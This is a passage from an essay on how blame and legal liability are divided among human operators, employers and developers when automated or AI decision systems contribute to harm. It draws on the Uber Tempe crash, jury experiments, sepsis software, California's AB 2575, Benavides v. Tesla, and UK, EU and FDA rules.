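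The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's weak regulation and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

The NTSB's ranking is open to question, because its own evidence was that a lone monitor would sooner or later stop watching. If a company can predict a failure and does nothing to prevent it, its decision looks at least as important as the failure. But research on complacency, which explains why a person's attention drifts from an uneventful road, does not excuse turning on a television show before the drive begins.

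### Who answered for the crash

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Uber would "likely not be at fault" and that she would not rule out charges against the operator. Uber soon settled with members of Herzberg's family. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, and in May 2018 the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off the operator. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

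Prosecutors charged only the operator. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber paid money and lost months of testing, while the operator got a criminal record. This fits Elish's prediction, but the difference may come from how criminal law works as well as from bias against operators. A prosecutor has to show that a particular defendant committed a crime, and phone records made that fairly easy in the operator's case. More than 1,000 people worked in Uber's self-driving division. One group may have designed the braking delay while another decided to remove the second operator, and neither decision would necessarily have killed anyone by itself. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the "problem of many hands".

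### Experiments on blame

Researchers cannot tell from real accidents whether people are biased against operators, because each operator acted differently. They can instead invent cases, vary what the operator does, and ask people whom they blame.

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery described system failures to people eligible for jury service. In one set of experiments, a partly automated car handed control to a person and then crashed. In another, an algorithm helped a person make a racially biased decision about bail. Participants put most of the fault on the person who received the handoff, rather than on the machine, its developers or the company responsible for it. They did so even when the person had little chance of doing better. The result was the same whether Avery asked about fault, blame, legal liability or proximate cause, the legal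 term for a cause close enough to the harm to create liability.

Avery also tested handoffs from one person to another. Participants divided the fault equally between the two people, so they were not simply blaming whoever acted last. Avery thinks people look for someone capable of acting morally. Participants assigned more fault to those they saw as moral actors, and a machine does not seem like one. Teaching people how difficult handoffs are appeared to reduce the bias somewhat, although Avery thinks this needs more research.

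In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control, one of them able to correct the other. Each driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might not put enough pressure on manufacturers to fix faulty software, and that national safety rules might be necessary.

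The two studies are compatible if Avery's participants saw a failed handoff as the person's mistake. In that case, people excuse an operator who did nothing wrong, but they readily find mistakes, often without asking whether anyone could have avoided them. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, so the bias could be smaller in court. It could also be larger if they watch a video like the one from Tempe, in which the operator looks up and gasps.

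Elish gives an example in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When technicians typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so they gave another. They could not tell that the first dose had been delivered unless the patient complained of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks this delay helped the technicians, because moral crumple zones tend to form in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

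Nobody could have responded to the alert that the Tempe operator received 0.2 seconds before impact, but her job was to watch the road all along, and the NTSB faulted her for not doing so in the seconds before the alert. Avery makes her sound more helpless than she was by treating the crash as another handoff, in which the software gave the operator control at the last second.

### When the worker deserves the blame

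Calling an operator a moral crumple zone risks excusing real negligence. Elish's definition requires the operator to have had limited control, but the Tempe operator could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering. Elish published her article before the NTSB finished its investigation, when it was still possible that the operator had been looking at Uber's tablet as part of her job. The phone records make Tempe a weaker example than it first appeared.

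A fairer judgment would depend on what the worker knew or could have found out, what she could have done, and how much time she had. The table shows how these criteria apply to the four cases.

| | Available information | Possible action | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Many alarms and a misleading water reading | Leave the emergency pumps on | Hours |
| Air France pilots | A stall warning that later stopped and restarted misleadingly | Lower the nose, though one pilot's stick could work against the other's | About four minutes |
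| Tempe operator | A clear view of Herzberg, if she had looked | Brake or steer | Two to four seconds |
| Therac-25 technicians | A display wrongly suggesting that the machine had given no dose | Stop treatment, if they had known | None before the first overdose |

The technicians deserve no blame on this evidence. The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of time, but time helps little when the main reading is wrong. The Air France pilots got a correct warning at first and knew the remedy, so they deserve some blame, though less than if the later warnings had made sense.

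The Tempe operator had the least time of anyone who could have prevented an accident, yet the case against her is the strongest. Her time to react has to be counted from when an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg, not from when she looked up, because otherwise she could use her own inattention as an excuse.

Workers are less to blame when their employer gives them too little time to check a system's recommendations. For example, a nurse may have only 90 seconds for each alert. If a wrong alert harms her patient and she would have needed six minutes to discover the error, most of the blame belongs to whoever set her workload. But she shares the blame if she ignored a dialysis catheter that anyone at the bedside could have seen in ten seconds.

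Investigators have to answer these questions without using what they learned afterwards. Once everyone knows that a valve was stuck, the reading that pointed to it looks obvious, and the 20 other alarms look like noise. To guard against this, they can show the same screens to several equally trained workers without telling them the outcome. If most of them make the same mistake, punishing the original worker will not prevent the next accident.

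Blaming a worker also does not automatically reduce the company's blame, because moral blame has no fixed total to divide, unlike the damages a court may have to split into percentages. Uber can be fully responsible for relying on one unsupervised person to notice what its software missed, even if the Tempe operator is fully responsible for watching television at work. Uber's later changes suggest that it could have taken better precautions. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and installed a camera system that alerts operators when they look away.

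Employers can make a worker look more blameworthy by writing a rule. Uber's ban on phone use by its self-driving car operators was reasonable, but the company seldom checked whether they obeyed it. A hospital could similarly use a written policy on independent judgment to blame a nurse who never had time to follow it.

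## How courts divide liability between worker, employer and developer

A court that awards damages has to decide how much each party pays, even though blaming one party morally doesn't necessarily make the others less to blame. The developer's share can depend on how the law treats a worker's failure to override the developer's software.

Suppose a hospital's software rates a patient as low-risk and recommends against testing for sepsis. The nurse accepts the rating. The patient has sepsis, gets antibiotics hours late and loses a leg, and a jury values the injury at $1 million. The patient can sue the nurse, the hospital and the developer, but must prove something different against each. The details vary among American states, but the general pattern is similar.

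### The claim against the nurse

The patient has to show that the nurse was negligent, meaning that she did not act as a reasonably competent nurse would have in the same situation, and that her negligence caused the injury. Following the software neither excuses her nor proves that she was careless. If the patient was feverish and confused, a competent nurse would probably have questioned the low rating. If the patient looked well and the only sign of trouble was a laboratory value that the software had misread, most competent nurses might have accepted the rating too.

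The patient's lawyer could use a hospital policy on independent judgment against her, and her own lawyer would answer with the staffing records.

A nurse seldom pays a malpractice award herself, because her employer or its insurer usually covers it. But if an insurer settles a malpractice claim on her behalf, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals can check before they hire her. Her licensing board may also open its own case.

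### The claim against the hospital

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the negligence of its staff in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If a jury finds a nurse negligent, the hospital has to pay damages for her mistake.

The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was careless, for example by buying the software without testing it on its own patients, ignoring nurses' complaints about missed cases, or giving each nurse more alerts than she could check. This claim doesn't require proof that the nurse did anything wrong, so a patient who wants to spare a sympathetic nurse can concentrate on the hospital's decisions.

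Many doctors, however, treat patients at a hospital that does not employ them, and the hospital is then often not liable for their mistakes. A doctor in this position who accepts the low-risk rating needs her own insurance, and the hospital has a financial reason to argue that the decision was hers.

### The claim against the developer

A patient suing the developer would usually rely on product liability, which makes the maker of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. The patient could argue that the software was defectively designed or that the developer failed to warn hospitals about its weaknesses.

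One wrong rating does not prove a defect, because software that is right 99 times in 100 still makes mistakes and may be the best anyone can build. The patient needs evidence that a safer design was feasible or that the developer knew of a weakness and did not disclose it. Such evidence sometimes exists. The California Assembly health committee's analysis of AB 2575 (2026) describes a sepsis tool that hundreds of American hospitals began using in 2017. The tool was highly accurate in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

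American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. If a court treats it as a service, the patient has to prove that the developer was negligent, which is usually harder. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, adds that it is difficult to establish what caused a clinical error when nobody can see how a system reached its output.

A developer may also invoke the learned-intermediary rule, under which a drug company generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient. The developer can argue that a clinician using its software plays the same role. The comparison is weaker for a nurse whose employer requires her to follow a protocol, because she may have little power to decide.

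In the past, courts tended to favour developers. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold the developers of healthcare AI liable.

### Would the nurse have made the mistake anyway?

The patient must also prove causation, usually by showing that the injury would probably not have happened without the defect. When a person makes the final decision, the developer can argue that that person would have made the same mistake without the software.

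The randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues shows how hard it can be to prove that a model caused a particular patient's harm. According to the health committee, clinicians diagnosed 73 percent of cases correctly without AI but only 62 percent with advice from a systematically biased model, which means about 27 errors per 100 cases without the model and 38 with it. If the model caused only those 11 extra errors, it was responsible for 29 percent of the errors clinicians made while using it. A patient harmed by one of the 38 errors could not show from these figures alone that the model probably caused it, even though the model plainly harmed patients as a group.

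Evidence about the particular case can help show that the software's low rating led the nurse not to order the test. She might testify that she was about to order it when the rating appeared, or the hospital's records might show that nurses always tested such patients before it bought the software. The nurse's testimony helps the patient's claim against the developer, but it also confirms that she gave up her own judgment.

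### Superseding cause

A developer that loses these arguments can still argue that there was a superseding cause, a later act that legally breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the harm, so that the earlier wrongdoer is not liable. The developer would say that its software only made a recommendation, that a trained nurse was there to catch mistakes, and that her failure to override the recommendation caused the injury.

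Courts usually ask whether a later careless act was foreseeable when deciding if it excuses an earlier one. If a driver leaves a broken-down truck across a dark road and an inattentive motorist hits it, the motorist's carelessness does not normally excuse the truck driver, because inattentive motorists are one of the reasons not to leave trucks there. Researchers have documented automation bias for decades, so a developer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a busy nurse accepting a wrong score.

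Under section 452 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential 1965 summary of American law, failing to prevent a harm that someone else set in motion is ordinarily not a superseding cause. This rule favours the patient when a clinician fails to override a harmful recommendation. But the section makes an exception where the whole duty to prevent the harm has shifted to the person who failed to prevent it, and a developer can claim that this happened when the hospital agreed to have a clinician check every output.

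The defence is therefore not easy to win. It can still be valuable, because a patient facing even a modest chance of getting nothing from the developer may settle for less.

### How the $1 million divides

Most American states now use some form of comparative fault, which divides damages among the parties by their share of the blame. Suppose a jury assigns 20 percent of the fault to a nurse who did not override an algorithm's recommendation, 30 percent to the hospital for its own decisions and 50 percent to the developer. If the court instead rules that the nurse's failure to override was a superseding cause, the developer is released, and the nurse and the hospital divide the full award in the same 20-to-30 proportion.

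| | If fault is shared | If the failure to override releases the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's share | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Hospital's share for its own decisions | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Developer's share | $500,000 | $0 |
| Hospital's total bill, including the nurse's share | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

The defence saves the developer $500,000 and costs the hospital the same amount. The patient receives $1 million either way, as long as everyone can pay. So although hospitals and developers lobbied together against AB 2575, their interests conflict once a patient sues both.

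The hospital gains little from using the same defence against its own nurse, because it has to pay for her negligence anyway. It could gain much more by using it against an independent doctor. If the doctor's failure to override released both the hospital and the developer, a doctor who was 20 percent at fault would owe the whole $1 million instead of $200,000.

If the developer is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the patient gets $500,000. If each party is liable for the whole award, the hospital has to pay all $1 million. In California, every party at fault can be made to pay all of the economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the award were for economic losses, the hospital would pay that amount and half of the remaining $400,000, so the patient would collect $800,000.

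### What AB 2575 would have changed

AB 2575, the California bill that the governor vetoed, would have added a liability clause to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.48. The clause covered anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system. If a patient sued, these defendants could not have argued that a health worker's failure to override the system's output was a superseding cause. In the example, the developer could not have avoided all liability by arguing that the nurse's mistake was a superseding cause.

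The clause prevented developers from escaping liability completely, but their share could still be very small. According to the June text on LegiScan, defendants could present other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and anyone else's comparative fault. A developer could therefore have argued that the nurse was 70 percent to blame, the hospital 20 percent and the software 10 percent. If the jury agreed, the developer would have paid $100,000.

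The words about foreseeability could have caused trouble because courts also consider foreseeability when deciding whether a later act is a superseding cause. A developer might have used the same evidence to argue instead that it could not have foreseen how the hospital would use its software and so was not legally responsible for the result. A judge would have had to decide where a permitted argument about foreseeability became the prohibited one.

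The clause also did not directly protect the nurse. Ortega's office said in a fact sheet, quoted by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, that workers should not "be held liable for any AI errors" when using their professional judgment. But the clause did not stop a patient from suing the nurse, and the developer still had an incentive to prove that she was careless. It would have helped her only indirectly, because keeping the developer in the case leaves less for her and her employer to pay.

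An early version of the bill would have required hospitals to tell staff that "health care entities and developers may be liable" for harm from AI. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis lists this notice among the parts that Ortega agreed to remove in April. The notice would not have changed anyone's legal liability, but it might have been useful to a nurse who thinks she alone will be held responsible for a mistake.

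Opponents wrote much less about the liability clause than about retaliation and paperwork. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), from a coalition of hospitals, doctors and companies, objects to "unprecedented liability provisions". But the harm it describes, that hospitals could not correct a worker who wrongly overrode the software, would have come from the ban on retaliation. The veto reasons that Holland & Knight report also concern retaliation, so a future bill containing only the liability clause could avoid both objections.

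### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California already bars a different defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code denies this defense to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Unlike the clause in AB 2575, the section is not limited to health care. It came from AB 316, a bill by Assemblymember Maggy Krell that became law in October 2025.

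The legislature acted mainly as a precaution. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reports no example of a defendant using this defence successfully. It cites a failed attempt from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

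TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that AB 316 might bar all evidence about an automated system, including evidence that someone else was at fault. The Senate then added a clause preserving other defences and evidence of comparative fault, according to the California Legislature's later analysis. AB 2575 copied that wording almost exactly.

A developer sued over the low-risk rating cannot argue that the software acted by itself, so it has to look for a person to blame, most obviously the nurse. AB 2575 would have complemented this rule by preventing the developer from using her failure to override the rating as a complete defense. Without AB 2575, developers can still raise that defense, which gives them somewhat more reason to put a human reviewer between their software and the patient.

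Section 1714.46 also covers people who "used" AI, which may include the nurse. If so, she cannot defend herself by saying that the software caused the harm autonomously. She can still argue that she acted reasonably, or that the developer and the hospital were more at fault.

### Contracts that move the bill

A jury decides who owes the patient, but a contract between the hospital and the developer may determine who finally pays. Although these contracts are usually confidential, some common terms are well known, and they can undo much of the court's division of liability.

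A disclaimer in the developer's contract with the hospital typically states that the software supports professional judgment and does not replace it. An injured patient did not sign that contract, so the disclaimer does not normally prevent her from suing. But the developer can show the jury the disclaimer as evidence that it warned the hospital not to rely on the software alone.

Another common contract term requires the hospital to have a qualified clinician verify each output before acting on it. This term gives the developer its best argument that the duty to prevent harm shifted to someone else, and the hospital pays for the clinician's time. If nurses don't have time to check every alert, the hospital breaks the contract every day, and nobody may notice until a patient sues.

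An indemnity is a promise to repay another party's losses. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer for claims that arise from patient care, the developer can pay the patient its $500,000 share and recover the money from the hospital. A cap on damages has a similar effect when the developer indemnifies the hospital. Suppose the developer promises to cover losses from defects, but only up to the $100,000 it receives in annual fees. If the patient collects the full $1 million from the hospital, the hospital can recover only $100,000 of the developer's share under that promise.

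AB 2575 would not have changed this, because its clause limited what defendants could argue in a lawsuit and did not mention contracts between companies. A developer barred from using the superseding-cause defence could have asked for a broader indemnity instead.

Ross Koppel and David Kreda criticised such terms in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2009. They argued that makers of health-records software had almost no liability, because contracts held them harmless and made clinicians responsible for catching the software's errors. Contracts may have changed since then, and large hospital groups can negotiate better ones, but smaller hospitals probably have less choice. In a 2023 survey that the health committee cites, 79 percent of American hospitals with predictive models used ones from their health-records supplier. Replacing that supplier to get a better indemnity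 would be extremely expensive.

### The developers' case

Developers have a serious argument for leaving most of the liability with hospitals. A developer does not choose the patients, train the nurses or decide how many alerts each nurse gets. A hospital can require a blood draw after a mild warning, or use a score designed for intensive care on an ordinary ward. If the developer has to pay for these decisions, it will charge every hospital more, including the careful ones, and hospitals will have less reason to be careful.

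The argument is strongest when the developer described the software's limits accurately and the hospital ignored them. It is weaker when the hospital could not have known about the fault. A June letter from the California Hospital Association and its allies, complaining about AB 2575, supports this point. They wrote that some details staff would receive "may not be available" even to the hospital using the tool. The health committee cites a 2022 survey by California's attorney general in which many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and knew little about the vendor's modelling.

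A hospital controls how its nurses use the software, while the developer knows more about why it might fail. Comparative fault suits this situation because a jury can assign each party a share of the fault for what it controlled. A rule that always blames the last person to use the software would give the developer less reason to share what it knows.

Another new California law, SB 503, should make the jury's job easier. From January 1, 2027, developers of clinical decision support must give hospitals a statement of intended uses and foreseeable risks, with documentation of the training data and the software's performance, according to Holland & Knight. Hospitals must monitor the software's effects. The law is about biased results, but the documents it requires could also show what a developer foresaw. If the developer warned in its statement that the software performs poorly for leukaemia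 patients, a hospital that used it on an oncology ward would struggle to blame the developer. The hospital would have a much stronger case if the developer knew of the problem and left it out.

### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI

Jurors assign percentages of fault, and researchers have tested how jurors treat clinicians who follow or reject AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each member of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged whether the physician was liable.

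According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, physicians who accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected a recommendation of nonstandard care and gave standard care instead got no similar protection.

The result for standard care is hard to interpret because a physician who rejected that advice also gave the patient unusual treatment. Jurors may have blamed her for the treatment rather than for ignoring the software. The result for nonstandard care is more informative. Jurors did not treat a physician who rejected nonstandard advice and gave standard care as less liable than one who followed the advice, even though legal scholars had argued that following it would increase liability.

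Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a more common situation, a missed diagnosis. More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality, and they judged the radiologist more harshly if AI had found it. Bernstein warned that missing something AI correctly finds could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

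AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the percentages on its website.

| Abnormality the radiologist missed | Held liable when AI found it | Held liable when AI also missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

The jurors may have been fair, since a bleed that software found was visible and a careful radiologist might have seen it. The bleed may have been hard to see if the software missed it too. But a hospital that adds AI to every scan also creates a record of every finding that a radiologist dismissed, and some of those findings will turn out to be real.

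When jurors learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. A nurse sued for dismissing an unreliable alert would therefore want to show the jury its false-alarm rate, which she can do only if someone has measured it.

How a radiologist reviews a scan can also affect whether jurors find fault. In a 2026 follow-up described by Penn State, mock jurors again read about a radiologist who reached the wrong conclusion. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the scan was reviewed once, but only 53 percent thought so when it was reviewed twice. Jurors may see a second review as a sign of independent judgment. An employer could give staff time for that review, or it could add a quick second signature that looks equally diligent in court.

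### Do law and jurors push clinicians to follow?

A clinician's legal risk in overriding software depends on what the software recommends. If she ignores an alarm that turns out to be correct, the documented warning can be used as evidence against her. If she follows a false alarm, the result is usually only an unnecessary test, which few patients would sue over.

Suppose 73 percent of jurors would hold a clinician liable for dismissing a true alarm, 5 percent would hold her liable for obeying a false one, and the damages would be the same in both cases. Under the earlier formula for a worker's threshold, a clinician who thought only of liability would have to be more than 94 percent sure the alarm was false before dismissing it. The 5 percent is a guess, and the damages from a needless test would normally be far smaller than those from dismissing a true alarm, which would raise her threshold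 further.

This is close to the 90 percent threshold that was best for the patient in the sepsis example, so pressure to obey sepsis alarms may do little harm. The pressure does more harm when obeying an alarm is dangerous, as it could have been for Adam Hart's patient.

When the software gives an all-clear, a clinician still has legal reasons to check. Ordering another test carries little legal risk, and half or more of the mock jurors held a radiologist liable even when the AI had missed the problem too. But a clinician who misses a problem looks less careless if the software agreed with her than if it disagreed, and a nurse who is short of time may accept that partial protection instead of checking.

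Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on the 2021 study, says in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm. If the doctor is right and the patient recovers, there is no injury to sue over.

These experiments, like those on blame after accidents, relied on people who read short scenarios rather than sitting through a trial. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury, and in some countries court-appointed experts decide liability. Nobody knew whether the American pattern holds in such systems, so Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) designed a cross-national study, described in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

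### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows how one jury divided fault between a person and an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car went through an intersection at the end of a road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

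Tesla blamed McGee alone. It argued that he was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

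Tesla would have owed nothing if the jury had accepted that McGee's inattention was the sole cause of the crash. Comparative fault allowed the jury to hold him mostly responsible and still make Tesla pay damages. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber escaped prosecution and the operator got a criminal record, although that case concerned criminal guilt rather than civil liability.

A jury might divide liability differently in a hospital case. Tesla sold its car directly to a driver, and the plaintiffs could cite the company's public statements about Autopilot. A developer of sepsis software sells to a hospital with its own experts, so the jury could also blame the hospital, not just the clinician or the developer.

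### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain has settled part of this question in advance through legislation. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without a person watching the road. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") generally cannot be convicted of an offence arising from how the vehicle drives. A government-approved company is responsible for the driving and faces regulatory penalties if it goes wrong.

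The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must stay fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the vehicle signals her to take over, the immunity ends after a set period for her to respond. This addresses the handover problem that Elish described, because blame cannot shift to her at the last second. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

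People injured by a vehicle that was driving itself have a separate route to compensation under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The vehicle's insurer pays them first, without their having to prove which part of the software failed, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The immunity would not have helped McGee or the operator in Tempe, since both were supposed to watch the road. Most nurses are in the same position, because hospitals use decision software expecting a clinician to check it. A hospital version of the British rule would protect nurses only where regulators had approved the software for use without that check. It would also remove one of the reasons nurses have to check, so regulators would need to set a demanding standard for approval.

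### The European Union's rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes the opposite approach to the superseding-cause defence. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced because a third party's carelessness or failure to act contributed to the harm along with the defect. If the low-risk rating came from defective software, the patient could collect the full amount from the developer, even if the nurse should have overridden the rating. The developer could then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. On the earlier percentages and a €1 million award, the developer would pay the patient €1 million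 and try to recover €500,000.

This goes further than AB 2575, which would have let the developer reduce the damages it owed by proving that the nurse was at fault. It also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, though indemnities between the companies can still shift the cost afterwards.

The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. They can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a developer that gave clinicians no workable way to disregard or reverse an output might face that presumption. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal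 link or both. The patient must first show that whatever the court is asked to presume is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

The directive covers manufacturers and certain other suppliers, so a claim that the hospital was careless still depends on each country's law of negligence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

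The withdrawal probably made little difference to the patient in this example. According to the proposal's introductory text, the directive did not need to cover harm caused by a person's own assessment when the AI had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm could be traced to a human decision in the ordinary way. A nurse's acceptance of the low-risk rating would probably have counted as that kind of decision, so the directive's new help with evidence would not have applied.

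## How the presence of a human reviewer exempts a system from regulation

If a nurse accepts a wrong recommendation from software, its developer may owe an injured patient less. Some regulations apply only when software decides without a person, so the nurse's presence can also exempt the developer or the hospital from rules meant to prevent the injury. This liability shield takes effect before anyone is hurt, and nobody has to prove that the nurse was careless. The exemption is reasonable if she really checks the software's output, but if she doesn't, the patient loses the protection of the regulation without gaining a human check.

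### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its developer to get clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress excluded clinical decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions (21 USC 360j(o)(1)(E)). It must not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors. It must display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms or a laboratory result. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

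The last condition relies on the professional's judgment in place of the FDA's. But it depends on what the developer intends her to be able to review, so software can meet it even if she never reviews anything.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers seeking the exemption explain which data the software uses, how they built and tested it, and which facts about the patient are relevant to the recommendation, including any that are missing. A nurse given this information would know far more about an alert than Melissa Beebe did.

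One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer discloses that it learned from 100,000 cases at 10 sites, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, partly because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record or what most influenced its suggestions. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to show doctors what their products' suggestions are based on, although in experiments, explanations have done little to stop clinicians from following biased advice.

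The FDA does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions. It reasons that professionals are unlikely to have time in an emergency to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure can be exempt from device rules, but a version that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA also regards software that detects sepsis and alerts a nurse as a device, even if the nurse is free to reject the alert.

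Developers can dispute this because the guidance is not binding. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has never settled when a decision counts as "time critical". A legal analysis in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care contexts.

The 2026 revision loosened the rules in other respects. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a single option, as long as only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), expects more products to reach the market without the agency's review.

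### When the professional could check but has no time

A professional can also run out of time because she has too many patients. In several examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that she will have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. One such program lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure.

Like the nurse with time for only 10 of her 40 alerts, a doctor who receives more of these recommendations than she can check must accept or reject most of them unread. The software is still exempt because none of the decisions is urgent and the information is available to her.

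The exemption assumes that the doctor has time to review the software's recommendations, but nobody is required to make sure she does. The developer can fairly say that it does not book the clinic's appointments, and the FDA does not control the clinic's staffing. The agency could examine the developer's intentions more closely. A company that advertised its software as a way for one doctor to see twice as many patients would struggle to show that it intended her to review each recommendation independently.

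### The SCHUFA ruling

European data-protection law has a similar boundary. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data. An employer that adds a person at the end of the process can argue that Article 22 does not apply.

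The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy to withhold the factors and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, but the lender could not explain the score.

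The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that companies could get around Article 22 if judges treated the score only as preparation for someone else's decision. The German court then had to decide whether national law allowed the scoring anyway, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

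Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because the people involved nearly always followed the score. The ruling only partly supports that reading, because the judges did not examine how any bank employee reviewed an application. They also stressed that three parties were involved, whereas a hospital that runs scoring software on its own patients both produces the score and acts on it. In the hospital's case, a court might ask instead whether staff took a real part in the decision.

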